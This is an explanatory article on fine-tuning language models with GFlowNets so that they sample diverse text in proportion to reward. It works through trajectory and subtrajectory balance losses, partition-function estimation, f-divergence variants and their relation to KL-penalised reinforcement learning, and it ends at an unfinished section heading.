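# Fine-tuning language models with GFlowNets to sample diverse text in proportion to reward

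## What does it mean to sample text in proportion to reward?

GFlowNet (generative flow network) fine-tuning trains a language model to produce each possible text with a probability proportional to that text's reward. Most reinforcement learning methods, which train a system by rewarding its outputs, aim to maximize the average reward. In the limit, this means writing the single best text every time. A GFlowNet writes better texts more often but still produces the other good ones. The method suits tasks with many acceptable answers, such as filling in the missing middle of a story.

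A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a stop token. The probability of a complete text y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Here the actions are tokens, so the policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a distribution over complete texts for a given prompt.

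The score r(y) is a raw rating of a finished text y, such as a classifier's output or the result of an answer checker. Scores may be negative, and they may not reflect whether the text reads like language. The reward R(y) is a positive weight, often one that combines the score with a reference model π_ref, a frozen language model (usually the starting point of training) whose probabilities keep the text fluent. A common choice is R(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where the reward temperature β sets how strongly the reward favors high scores. The partition function Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts, and dividing by Z turns rewards into probabilities. The goal of training is to make the policy match the resulting target distribution, π*(y) = R(y)/Z.

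### Three completions

Suppose the prompt is "To wake up, she drank" and only three completions are possible. Their rewards are 6, 3 and 1, so Z is 10.

| Completion | Reward | Maximiser | Proportional sampler | Proportional to squared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a coffee | 6 | 100% | 60% | 78% |
| a tea | 3 | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| cold water | 1 | 0% | 10% | 2% |

Squaring the rewards gives 36, 9 and 1, which makes the split in the last column sharper. Higher powers bring sampling closer to always choosing the text with the highest reward. In the recipe with β, halving β squares the factor that depends on the score.

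Sampling more varied text lowers the average reward. The maximiser averages 6, the sampler with squared rewards about 5.3, and the proportional sampler 4.6. One reason to accept a lower average is doubt about the reward. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a reward is often an imperfect proxy for the property people care about, and that sampling in proportion to it avoids relying entirely on the output the proxy scores highest. If the judge is wrong about coffee, the maximiser still writes it every time, while the proportional sampler writes something else 40% of the time. If the judge is right and the user needs one answer, the maximiser is the better tool.

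Sampling in proportion to reward also depends more on the reward's exact values than maximising does. Multiplying all three rewards by ten changes nothing, but adding ten to each gives 16, 13 and 11, so the sampler would write the completions 40%, 32.5% and 27.5% of the time. A maximiser would write "a coffee" every time in either case. Low-reward texts can also make up most of the samples if there are enough of them. Adding a thousand poor completions with a reward of 0.1 each raises Z from 10 to 110, so the three original completions together appear only 9% of the time. Real language has a similarly long tail of poor completions, which is one reason for sharpening the target.

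### Why nobody can sample the target directly

With three completions, the sampler only has to add up three rewards. It can also sample one token at a time. The completions that begin with "a" have a total reward of 9 and the one that begins with "cold" has a reward of 1, so the first token should be "a" 90% of the time. After "a", the next token should be "coffee" with probability 6/9, which gives that completion a probability of 0.9 × 6/9 = 60%, as in the table. Choosing each token this way requires the total reward of all the texts that could still follow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, choosing the first token would require adding up the rewards of about 10⁹⁴ texts.

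Computing the reward of one text is easy compared with sampling texts in proportion to reward. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a story that begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. The reward of a candidate middle sentence is the probability that a language model gives to the whole story including that sentence. Computing it for "She ate a mouse" takes one pass through the model. Sampling middle sentences in proportion to this reward is harder, because the model writes from left to right and its next-token probabilities don't take the ending into account.

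*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that lowering a model's sampling temperature at each token does not sample from a sharpened version of the model's distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model can produce three two-token texts: "a b" with probability 0.4, and "b a" and "b b" with 0.3 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and renormalising gives "a b" a probability of 47%, the highest of the three. Squaring token by token gives it only 31%, less than either of the other two, because "b" is the more likely first token: its two continuations add up to 0.6.

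Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the target distribution. In the simplest case, a text's reward is its probability under the reference model if it has some property, and zero otherwise (a small relaxation of the rule that rewards are positive). The procedure draws texts from the reference model until one has the property. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that the average number of draws needed is one divided by the property's probability. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 responses therefore takes an average of 100,000 generations per sample.

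Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids Z by using only ratios of rewards. The Metropolis-Hastings version starts from some text, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it. If each move is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, a move from tea to coffee is always accepted, and a move from coffee to tea is accepted with probability 3/6, or half the time. After enough steps, the chain visits the three drinks in the ratio 6:3:1. But when good texts are far apart, with poor ones in between, a chain that makes small changes can take exponentially long to get from one group of good texts to another. Karan and Du note that long sequences make this worse. Each new prompt also needs a new chain.

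Amortised inference moves this computation into training. The developer trains a model once to approximate the target, and each later sample takes one ordinary generation. An MCMC chain does not learn from the texts it tries, but a network trained on those texts and their rewards may pick up a pattern and find good texts in regions nobody has searched, as Jain and colleagues argue. The network may also generalise to new prompts. However, there is no guarantee that its approximation is good, whereas Metropolis-Hastings converges if it runs long enough.

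The case for amortising on grounds of speed alone is weaker than it was in 2023, because the alternatives have become faster. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured Metropolis-Hastings sampling from a sharpened language model at 10 to 43 times the waiting time of ordinary generation. Their own sampler, which grows several candidate texts in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of promising ones, took between 0.8 and 3.3 times as long as ordinary generation. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods took 28.3 and 1.61 times as long. If training an amortised sampler took as long as 100,000 generations, it would save time overall after about 3,700 samples compared with the slower method, but only after about 164,000 compared with the faster one. This comparison somewhat favours the parallel sampler, since it counts waiting time rather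 than total computation, and it concerns a target that needs no outside judge.

### From molecules to text

GFlowNets began in drug discovery. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced them to generate varied batches of candidate molecules for laboratory tests. The reward came from a neural network that predicted, with little compute, how well a molecule binds to a protein. The paper compares building a molecule to water flowing through pipes. An amount Z enters at the empty molecule, divides at every choice of the next fragment, and leaves at each finished molecule x in the amount R(x). Inflow equals outflow at every junction. If a generator chooses each pipe with probability equal to its share of the flow leaving the junction, it produces x with probability R(x)/Z. The sum of 9 behind the token "a"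 in the drinks example is such a flow.

A chemist can assemble the same molecule in many orders, and a method that treats each order as a separate object will oversample molecules that can be assembled in more orders. The flow equations correct for this. A text written from left to right can be produced in only one order, so it doesn't need the correction.

The GFlowNet's molecules were more varied. Among the top 1,000 samples from each method, the average structural similarity between pairs (where 1 means identical) was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for an MCMC method and 0.62 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reward-maximising algorithm. The search space held up to 10¹⁶ states, far fewer than the number of possible 20-token texts.

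*Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) traces how other researchers applied the method to biological sequences, causal structure and combinatorial optimisation. Hu and colleagues applied it to language models. Their policy starts as a copy of a pretrained model, and the same pretrained model can supply the reward. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists later applications, including red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave) and mathematical reasoning. The training losses, chiefly trajectory balance and subtrajectory balance, are squared errors that reach zero on every text only when the policy equals the target. They can be computed on off-policy data, meaning texts that the current policy did not generate, so training can reuse earlier texts and their rewards from a replay buffer.

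### The random-number test

Hu and colleagues begin with an experiment small enough to check completely. They asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, but its answers were far from uniform. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model with PPO and another with a GFlowNet objective, and plotted 512,000 numbers generated by each.

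After PPO training, the model wrote valid numbers, but their distribution was still heavily skewed. PPO is a policy gradient method, which means it adjusts the model's parameters in the direction Σ R(y)·∇π(y), where ∇ denotes the rate of change with respect to those parameters. Once the model writes only valid integers, and each earns the same reward c, this sum equals c·∇Σπ(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so the rate of change of their sum is zero, however skewed the distribution is. Any distribution over valid integers therefore maximises expected reward, whereas sampling in proportion to reward requires the uniform distribution. Reinforcement learning often adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model, but this would not remove the skew, because the skew comes from the reference model.

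Hu and colleagues measured the difference between the policy and the target with the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*), which is the average of log(π(y)/π*(y)) over texts that the policy writes. It is zero when the two distributions coincide. The forward divergence, KL(π*‖π), averages over texts from the target instead, so it rises when the policy misses some of them. The divergence from uniform was 3.37 for the original model and 9.75·10⁻⁵ after GFlowNet training. With natural logarithms, a model that divides its answers evenly among three or four of the 101 integers would have a divergence of about 3.37. That is severe mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its output on a few of the many good answers. Even a perfectly uniform generator would show a divergence of about 100/(2 × 512,000), or 9.8·10⁻⁵, by chance in 512,000 draws. If Hu and colleagues computed their figure from that many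 draws, this test cannot distinguish the trained model from a perfect one.

Newer models also favor certain numbers, as GPT-J does. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the model studied most closely answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Instruction tuning seems to cause much of this bias. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models were much closer to uniform before instruction tuning, and in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), all 15 usable pairs of models were less uniform after it.

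The experiment is only modest evidence for GFlowNets in particular, though. Hu and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, could achieve the same result if the examples were random integers. Later work supports this. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) used fine-tuning to spread out the answers of models that had failed to produce all ten allowed numbers in 1,000 attempts. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on known distributions, partly using sampled numbers as examples. The error on distributions absent from training typically fell by a factor of two to four, though some models got worse at arithmetic.

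Supervised training of this kind needs samples from the target distribution. Any computer can easily generate them for random integers, but they are much harder to get for the missing sentence in the cat story. Unless a developer does all the computation that rejection sampling or MCMC requires, they would need the sampler that the training is supposed to produce.

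## How do trajectory balance and subtrajectory balance train the model?

Trajectory balance (TB) and subtrajectory balance (SubTB) both use the flows from the water-pipe comparison. In the drinks example, the flow is 10 at the empty text and 9 at the token "a". For real text, the sums that give these flows are infeasible to compute, so both losses use relations between flows in which the unknown sums either cancel or become quantities that can be estimated during training.

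### From conserved flow to a loss

Let F(s) be the flow through a partly built object s, and F(s→s′) the flow along the pipe from s to its extension s′. The forward policy P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′)/F(s) is the share of the flow leaving s that goes to s′. The backward policy P_B(s|s′) = F(s→s′)/F(s′) is the share of the flow arriving at s′ that came from s. Both definitions contain F(s→s′), so

F(s) · P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) · P_B(s|s′)

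This is the detailed balance condition. To derive TB, Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, combined such conditions along a complete path from the empty object s₀ to a finished object x. When the equations for all the steps are multiplied together, every intermediate flow appears once on each side and cancels. Only the flow at the start, Z, and the flow at the end, R(x), remain:

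Z · P_F(s₁|s₀) · … · P_F(x|s_{n−1}) = R(x) · P_B(s₀|s₁) · … · P_B(s_{n−1}|x)

For "a coffee", the left side is 10 × 9/10 × 6/9 = 6. The 9 cancels, so we don't need to know it.

The backward policy corrects for molecules that can be assembled in several orders. For example, if Z = 10 and a molecule with a reward of 6 has two orders, a backward policy that treats them equally gives each a factor of 1/2. Each order should then have a probability of 0.3, so the molecule appears 60% of the time. Without that factor, each order would need a probability of 0.6, which is impossible because the two would add up to 1.2.

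In left-to-right text, the only way to undo a step is to delete the last token, so every prefix has exactly one predecessor, and the prefixes form a tree whose branches never rejoin. All the flow that reaches "a coffee" comes from "a", and the backward probability is 1 at every step. (This holds for sequences of tokens. If a tokeniser can split one string in two ways, the method treats them as two texts.) The equation shrinks to Z·π(y) = R(y). Taking logarithms, moving everything to one side and squaring gives the TB loss for text:

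L_TB(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

The quantity inside the brackets is the residual. With the correct Z, it is positive for texts the model writes too often and negative for texts it writes too rarely.

If the residual is zero for every text, then π(y) = R(y)/Z, where Z is the value learned in training. Since probabilities add up to 1, Z must equal the sum of all the rewards. A developer therefore doesn't need to know Z in advance, because the loss can't be zero for every text if Z is wrong. Whitammer and colleagues prove the same for objects with many construction paths, provided that all rewards are positive.

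### The loss on three drinks

With rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the true Z is 10. If the policy starts out writing each completion a third of the time, the residual for "a coffee", which has a reward of 6, is log(10 × 1/3 ÷ 6), or about −0.59.

| Completion | Reward | Residual | Residual minus the mean | Probability after one step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a coffee | 6 | −0.59 | −0.83 | 43% | 60% |
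| a tea | 3 | 0.11 | −0.14 | 34% | 30% |
| cold water | 1 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 23% | 10% |

For a single text, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is 2 × residual × ∇log π(y), and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the model samples "a coffee", the update raises that text's probability. If it samples "a tea", the update lowers that text's probability slightly, and if it samples "cold water", the update lowers that text's probability a lot.

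However, the three probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Averaged over texts drawn from the policy, the update to each probability depends on how its residual compares with the mean residual, which is 0.24 here. Tea's residual is below the mean, so its probability first rises from 33.3% to 33.9%, even though the residual is positive and the target is only 30%. Later steps bring tea down to 30%. (The table assumes a gradient step of size 0.5 and one adjustable logit per completion, which is a number whose exponential is proportional to the completion's probability.)

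At the target, all three residuals are zero, because 10 × 0.6 ÷ 6, 10 × 0.3 ÷ 3 and 10 × 0.1 ÷ 1 all equal 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The gradient is then zero for each text, not only on average. Whitammer and colleagues use this to compare TB with the usual policy-gradient estimate of the reverse KL divergence. When the training texts come from the current policy, the two gradients have the same average, up to a constant factor. Near the target, though, the TB gradient is less noisy, because each sampled text still contributes a nonzero gradient to the usual estimate, and these contributions cancel only on average.

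### Learning log Z or estimating it

Z is unknown in practice. One of the two common ways to supply it, used by Whitammer and colleagues, is to make log Z a trainable number. Positive residuals push it down and negative ones push it up, so it follows a moving average of log R(y) − log π(y). They found it helpful to give log Z a higher learning rate than the rest of the model. In their experiments on a small grid, they used 0.1 for log Z and 0.001 for the policy.

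Estimating Z is difficult for a language model because every prompt has its own Z. The developer has to store one number per prompt or train a network that predicts log Z from the prompt, and that network may be wrong on prompts that were rare in training. An error in log Z shifts all the residuals for a prompt by the same amount. If training starts from Z = 1 in the drinks example, the residuals are −2.89, −2.20 and −1.10, so training pushes up the probability of every text it samples, including "cold water".

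This shift averages out over texts drawn from the policy itself, for the same reason that PPO could not remove the skew in the random-number test, and only adds noise. With texts from another source, it does not average out, and the model partly learns to imitate whatever the source contains until log Z catches up.

The alternative is to draw several texts y₁, …, y_B for the same prompt and estimate log Z from them:

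log Ẑ = average of [log R(yᵢ) − log π(yᵢ)]

*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) traces this estimate to VarGrad, a method from variational inference, which approximates one distribution with another that is easier to sample. The estimate needs no separate network, and it makes the average squared residual equal to the variance of log R(y) − log π(y) within the group, hence the name "log-variance loss".

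For a group containing one of each drink, the three values under the uniform policy are log 18, log 9 and log 3. Their average is 2.06, which gives Ẑ = 7.9 instead of 10. The residuals become −0.83, −0.14 and 0.96, the same as in the table's fourth column. Log Ẑ is too low by exactly the mean of the residuals computed with the true Z, and this mean contributes nothing to the average on-policy gradient. For texts drawn from the policy, the expected shortfall in log Ẑ equals the reverse KL divergence between policy and target, so it goes to zero as the policy approaches the target.

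Estimating Z this way requires at least two texts per prompt, and usually more. With a single text, the estimate makes the residual zero whatever the reward, so the model learns nothing. Small groups also make the estimate noisy. With exactly two texts, Z cancels and the loss compares their values of log π(y) − log R(y). Work on red-teaming uses this idea under the name contrastive trajectory balance. With larger groups, the loss compares every pair at once, since a variance is half the average squared difference between pairs.

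Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with a version that needs less computation, according to Fawkes and Hartford. The reference model was the slightly older policy that had generated the texts, and the developers used the group's average score to estimate β·log Z. This avoids running the current model over the whole group before the update. The estimate is exact if the policy has not changed since generating the texts, and close if it has changed only a little or if β is small.

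### Balancing parts of a text

TB gives every token in a text the same multiplier because the logarithm of π(y) is a sum over tokens. When a text has a large positive residual, training therefore lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the good choices. A small residual can also result from errors that nearly cancel. Under the uniform policy, the residual for "a tea" is only 0.11, but the model chooses "a" as the first token with probability 2/3 instead of 9/10, and then "tea" with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Training can separate these two errors only by comparing "a tea" with other texts.

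The earlier detailed balance loss squares the error of one step at a time, using a network that estimates the flow F(s). If the model finds a surprisingly good text, the correction reaches the last step first, and later updates carry it back towards the beginning.

Whitammer and colleagues tested this difference on strings of 120 bits, which small transformers wrote from left to right in pieces of 1 to 10 bits. The model trained with a local loss matched the rewards better when it wrote longer pieces and so took fewer steps, as this explanation predicts. TB did best at every piece length. The researchers also generated peptides (short proteins), using a classifier of antimicrobial activity as the reward. Under TB, the best 100 of 2,048 peptides had an average reward of 0.85 and an average edit distance from one another of 18.4, compared with 0.78 and 12.6 under the local loss. Soft actor-critic,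 a reinforcement learning method that also encourages randomness, reached a reward of 0.80 but a distance of only 8.4. These models had three layers and were trained from scratch, so the results support whole-sequence losses in general but are not evidence about fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

SubTB lies between the two extremes. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, multiply the detailed balance conditions along a segment of the path instead of the whole path. The flows inside the segment cancel and those at its two ends remain. For text, where the backward probabilities are 1, the loss on the segment from prefix sᵢ to prefix sⱼ is

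L_SubTB(i, j) = (log F(sᵢ) + log π(yᵢ₊₁ … yⱼ | sᵢ) − log F(sⱼ))²

The reward replaces the flow at a complete text. A one-token segment gives detailed balance, and a segment covering the whole text gives TB, with F(s₀) as Z.

With the correct flow of 9 at "a", the segment from the start to "a" has a residual of log(10 × 2/3 ÷ 9), or −0.30, and the segment from "a" to "a tea" has one of log(9 × 1/2 ÷ 3), or 0.41. These add up to the TB residual of 0.11, but SubTB penalises the two errors separately, so it raises the probability of "a" and lowers that of "tea" after "a".

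A path of n steps has n(n+1)/2 segments, which is 210 for 20 steps and 500,500 for 1,000. Madan and colleagues take a weighted average of the losses of all the segments in a text, where each segment's weight is λ raised to the power of its length. This average approaches the detailed balance loss as λ approaches zero and the TB loss as λ grows without limit. Although the number of terms grows quadratically, one forward and one backward pass through the networks are enough to compute all the probabilities and flows, and the rest is addition and subtraction.

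SubTB requires learning the flow F(s). In TB, the feedback on a prefix depends on which continuation the model happened to sample, and another sample might have given a very different residual. SubTB replaces part of this continuation with the learned flow at the end of a segment, which reduces the noise but biases the gradient when the flow estimate is wrong. Madan and colleagues compare this with actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning, which accept a similar bias to reduce noise. They report that, on two synthetic and four real-world domains, SubTB approached the target in fewer training steps and depended less on the choice of settings.

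### Text that can stop at any prefix

Ordinary text has a property that removes the need to learn F(s). A language model can emit the stop token, written ⊤, after any prefix s, which turns s into the complete text s⊤. The flow along this stopping branch is F(s)·π(⊤|s). The branch leads only to s⊤, so at the target its flow has to equal the reward R(s⊤). Therefore

F(s) = R(s⊤) / π(⊤|s)

Substituting this for both flows in the SubTB loss gives the version that Hu and colleagues used to fine-tune language models:

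L(i, j) = (log R(sᵢ⊤) − log π(⊤|sᵢ) + log π(yᵢ₊₁ … yⱼ | sᵢ) − log R(sⱼ⊤) + log π(⊤|sⱼ))²

Z does not appear, and neither does a network for the flows. The language model's own stopping probabilities do that work.

Suppose the model can now either stop after "a coffee" or add "slowly", after which it always stops. The flow of 6 through "a coffee" is split into 4 units for stopping there and 2 for "a coffee slowly". If the current policy stops after "coffee" half the time, the formula gives "a coffee" a flow of 4 ÷ 1/2 = 8. Half of that, 4 units, would go to "a coffee slowly", but its reward is only 2. The residual is log 2, or 0.69, and training makes stopping more likely and "slowly" less likely. When the probability of stopping reaches 2/3, the formula gives a flow of 6, and the third that continues to "a coffee slowly" equals its reward of 2, so the residual is zero.

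The subtrajectory balance loss compares R(sᵢ⊤) with R(sⱼ⊤) for every pair of prefixes, so it needs a reward for each prefix as though the text had ended there, whereas TB needs only the reward of the finished text. The amount of extra computation depends on the reward. If the target is a sharpened version of the reference model, one pass over the text gives the probability of every prefix and of stopping after it. In the story about the hungry cat, the reward includes the probability of the ending given the middle sentence. A middle sentence of 20 tokens has 21 prefixes, counting the empty one, so computing the rewards takes up to 21 evaluations of the ending instead of one. If the reward comes from checking a final answer, a half-finished solution may have no useful reward.

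A text with n tokens before the stop token has n+1 prefixes, so the stopping probability of each prefix appears in n of the squared terms. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, argue that training can therefore reduce many terms at once by changing when the model stops, without improving which words it chooses. They call the resulting bias in text length "termination drift" and propose a loss, RapTB, to prevent it. The exact solution is still correct, since every term is zero when the model matches the target distribution, but the bias may affect how training proceeds and which model it produces if it doesn't reach that solution.

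| Loss | What it needs besides the policy | Rewards per text | Squared terms for n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB, learned Z | log Z for each prompt | 1 | 1 |
| TB, estimated Z | several texts per prompt | 1 | 1 |
| SubTB (Madan and colleagues) | a learned flow for each prefix | 1 | about n²/2 |
| SubTB (Hu and colleagues) | nothing further | n + 1 | about n²/2 |

TB's single term contains the sum of all the token log-probabilities, so the residual can become very large on long texts. Some training recipes therefore normalise the residual by length.

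### Why the training texts can come from any source

Every loss so far is zero on each text separately once the policy equals the target, so the solution doesn't depend on how often each text appears in training. Suppose a source supplies "a coffee" 10% of the time, "a tea" 10% and "cold water" 80%. Supervised fine-tuning on this source would teach the model to write the drinks in those proportions. The average TB loss on the same texts would be zero only at 60%, 30% and 10%, the proportions set by the reward, because a weighted average of squares with positive weights is zero only if every square is zero.

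The source must have full support, meaning that it gives every possible text some chance of appearing. If it never supplies "cold water", the loss is zero whenever Z·π is 6 for coffee and 3 for tea. Probabilities of 60% for coffee, 30% for tea and 10% for cold water satisfy this with Z = 10, but so do 20%, 10% and 70% with Z = 30. In the second case, the model writes "cold water" most of the time.

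A language model gives every token sequence a positive probability unless the developer restricts its sampling, so full support is easy to achieve on paper. In a finite training run, though, almost all possible texts never come up. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out how much a small loss then guarantees. For text and the TB loss with the correct Z, their bound is

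KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖π) ≤ c · √(C · average squared residual)

Here c is the total absolute difference between the probabilities under the policy and under the target, which is at most 2. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, over all texts, of a text's share of c to its share of the training texts.

In the drinks example with a uniform policy and uniform training texts, c is 0.53, C is 1.5 and the average squared residual is 0.60, so the bound is 0.51. The true sum of the two divergences is 0.44. If "cold water" makes up only one training text in a thousand, C rises to about 440, because that text accounts for 44% of the disagreement. The bound is then 17 times larger for the same measured loss. A low training loss is good evidence only if the training texts include those that the model gets wrong. Nobody can calculate C for a real language model, because that requires knowing the target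 probabilities.

### Replacing the squared loss

The argument for off-policy training holds for any penalty that is zero when the residual is zero and positive otherwise, not just the square, because all such penalties have the same solution. Fawkes and Hartford work out what the choice of penalty does change. Let Δ(y) = log π(y) − log π*(y), which is the TB residual with the correct Z, and let ℓ(Δ) be any smooth, strictly convex function with its minimum at zero.

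They prove that, on texts drawn from the policy, the average gradient of ℓ(Δ) is the gradient of some f-divergence. An f-divergence averages f(π(y)/π*(y)) over texts drawn from the target, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The forward and reverse KL divergences are both f-divergences. They also show how to construct the matching loss for a given f-divergence. Half the squared loss corresponds to the reverse KL divergence. The table compares this loss with two others on texts that the model writes 100 times too rarely or too often.

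| Loss ℓ(Δ) | Matching divergence on policy | Loss if 100 times too rare | Loss if 100 times too frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^Δ − Δ − 1 | Pearson χ² | 3.6 | 94.4 |
| Δ²/2 | reverse KL | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1 | forward KL | 94.4 | 3.6 |

The squared loss penalizes a text equally for being too rare or too frequent by the same factor. But on-policy training uses the model's own samples, so a text that the model writes 100 times too rarely seldom appears in training to be corrected. On-policy TB can therefore settle on a few good answers and neglect the rest, even though its only exact solution covers them all. The forward KL loss compensates by making a much larger correction when such a text does appear. The Pearson loss instead makes its largest corrections to texts that are too frequent.

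In the drinks example, if training starts from the uniform policy, the squared loss first raises the probability of tea and later lowers it. The forward KL loss lowers it from the first step, because its average on-policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the current one.

The choice of loss also changes the estimate of Z. Fawkes and Hartford choose the value of log Z that minimises the loss over the group of texts. The squared loss gives the average of logarithms described earlier, while the forward KL loss gives the logarithm of the average of R(y)/π(y). With one of each drink, the average of R(y)/π(y) is (18 + 9 + 3)/3, which is exactly 10. In a realistic group, a few texts with very large ratios can dominate this average.

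The match with a divergence no longer holds in general when training is off policy. The target is still guaranteed to be the solution, given enough coverage and a model flexible enough to represent it. The choice of loss then affects which errors training corrects first and, if the model can't fit the target exactly, which errors remain. Valence Labs, where the work began, stresses in its blog post *f-Trajectory Balance* that developers can reuse rare successful texts from older or more exploratory models and still choose how strongly training favours variety.

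The experiments agree with the theory where it applies. On a grid with high rewards near its four corners, models trained with the forward KL loss reached all four regions, and did so sooner than with standard TB, while the model trained with the Pearson loss never got beyond the first region it reached. For molecules, Fawkes and Hartford used a family of losses in which α = 0 gives forward KL, α = 1 gives TB and α = 2 gives Pearson. Setting α to 0.75 produced more varied molecules than TB, and 1.2 led to mode collapse. Moving from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the best combination of variety and reward. They kept α near 1 because more extreme values made training unstable, as one would expect from losses that grow exponentially.

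This problem is worse for language models with a small β. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, exp(r/β) can reach e²⁰⁰. Fawkes and Hartford therefore multiply the residual by β before applying the loss. This also brings the slopes of the losses closer together. At a scaled residual of −1, the slopes are −0.6 for Pearson, −1 for reverse KL and −1.7 for forward KL, a far smaller spread than on the unscaled residuals above.

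They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on school and competition mathematics, using texts that were 50 updates old. Even with this delay, losses closer to forward KL kept the output more varied and losses closer to Pearson favoured reward, as predicted. A tuned version of PPO gave inconsistent results across model families. The theorem about divergences doesn't cover such old texts, so these results are evidence that its predictions still apply to them. However, the comparison measured reward and entropy (how spread out a model's output is), and a model can have high entropy without giving each answer its target probability.

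## How does this differ from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty?

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they often subtract from the reward r a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model π_ref. This penalised objective has the same optimum as a GFlowNet with the reward π_ref·exp(r/β). If both methods train on the policy's own samples, their average gradients also point in the same direction. The methods can still differ in their training data, the noise in their updates and the target developers choose.

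### Two forms of one objective

KL-penalised reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is the average over texts that the policy writes. The target distribution is π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β·log π*(y) − β·log π_ref(y) + β·log Z

The penalty is β times the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y). When we average the score over the policy's texts and subtract the penalty, the terms with log π_ref cancel:

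E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The policy has no effect on β·log Z, and the divergence on the right is zero only when the policy equals the target. J therefore reaches its maximum, β·log Z, only at the target.

To check this on the three drinks, suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes each drink a third of the time. Scores of 2.89, 2.20 and 1.10 then give the earlier rewards of 6, 3 and 1.

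| Policy (coffee, tea, water) | Average score | KL from reference | J | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.89 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 | 0.24 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.50 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to log 10, or 2.30, in every row. Always writing "a coffee" gets the highest score but the lowest J.

Conversely, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can target any positive reward R. If the score is β·log(R/π_ref), the optimum is R/Z. When the reference is uniform, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus. With this bonus, the optimum of PPO's objective in the random-number test would have been the uniform distribution over valid integers. Because PPO lacked this bonus, the test compared two targets as well as two algorithms.

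### The same gradient on the policy's own samples

The average gradient of the trajectory balance loss, over texts that the policy writes, is

E_π[∇L_TB] = 2·E_π[(log π(y) − log R(y) + log Z)·∇log π(y)]

The reverse KL divergence is the sum over all texts of π(y)·(log π(y) − log π*(y)). Its gradient has two parts, by the product rule. The first is the sum of ∇π(y)·(log π(y) − log π*(y)). Since ∇π = π·∇log π and log π* = log R − log Z, this equals the average above without the factor of 2. The second is the sum of π(y)·∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the total probability and therefore zero. Hence

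E_π[∇L_TB] = 2·∇KL(π‖π*) = −(2/β)·∇J(π)

*GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves the first equality in a more general form that also covers objects that can be built in several orders. In the drinks example, one TB step of size 0.5 moved the policy's probabilities from a third each to 43%, 34% and 23%. A policy-gradient step of size 1 on J gives the same probabilities.

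Log Z acts as a baseline, a number that a reinforcement learning algorithm subtracts from the score to reduce noise without changing the average gradient. Whitammer and colleagues show that learning log Z with a learning rate of η/2 gives the same updates as a baseline that follows a running average with step size η. Estimating log Z from a group of texts corresponds to computing the baseline from that group. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, similarly subtracts the average score of several answers to one prompt.

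Trajectory balance is less noisy near the target than policy gradients without a baseline, but most reinforcement learning algorithms use a baseline, which narrows this advantage. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) suggests that minimising the KL divergence directly can be the better choice, because it avoids estimating Z.

### Path consistency learning

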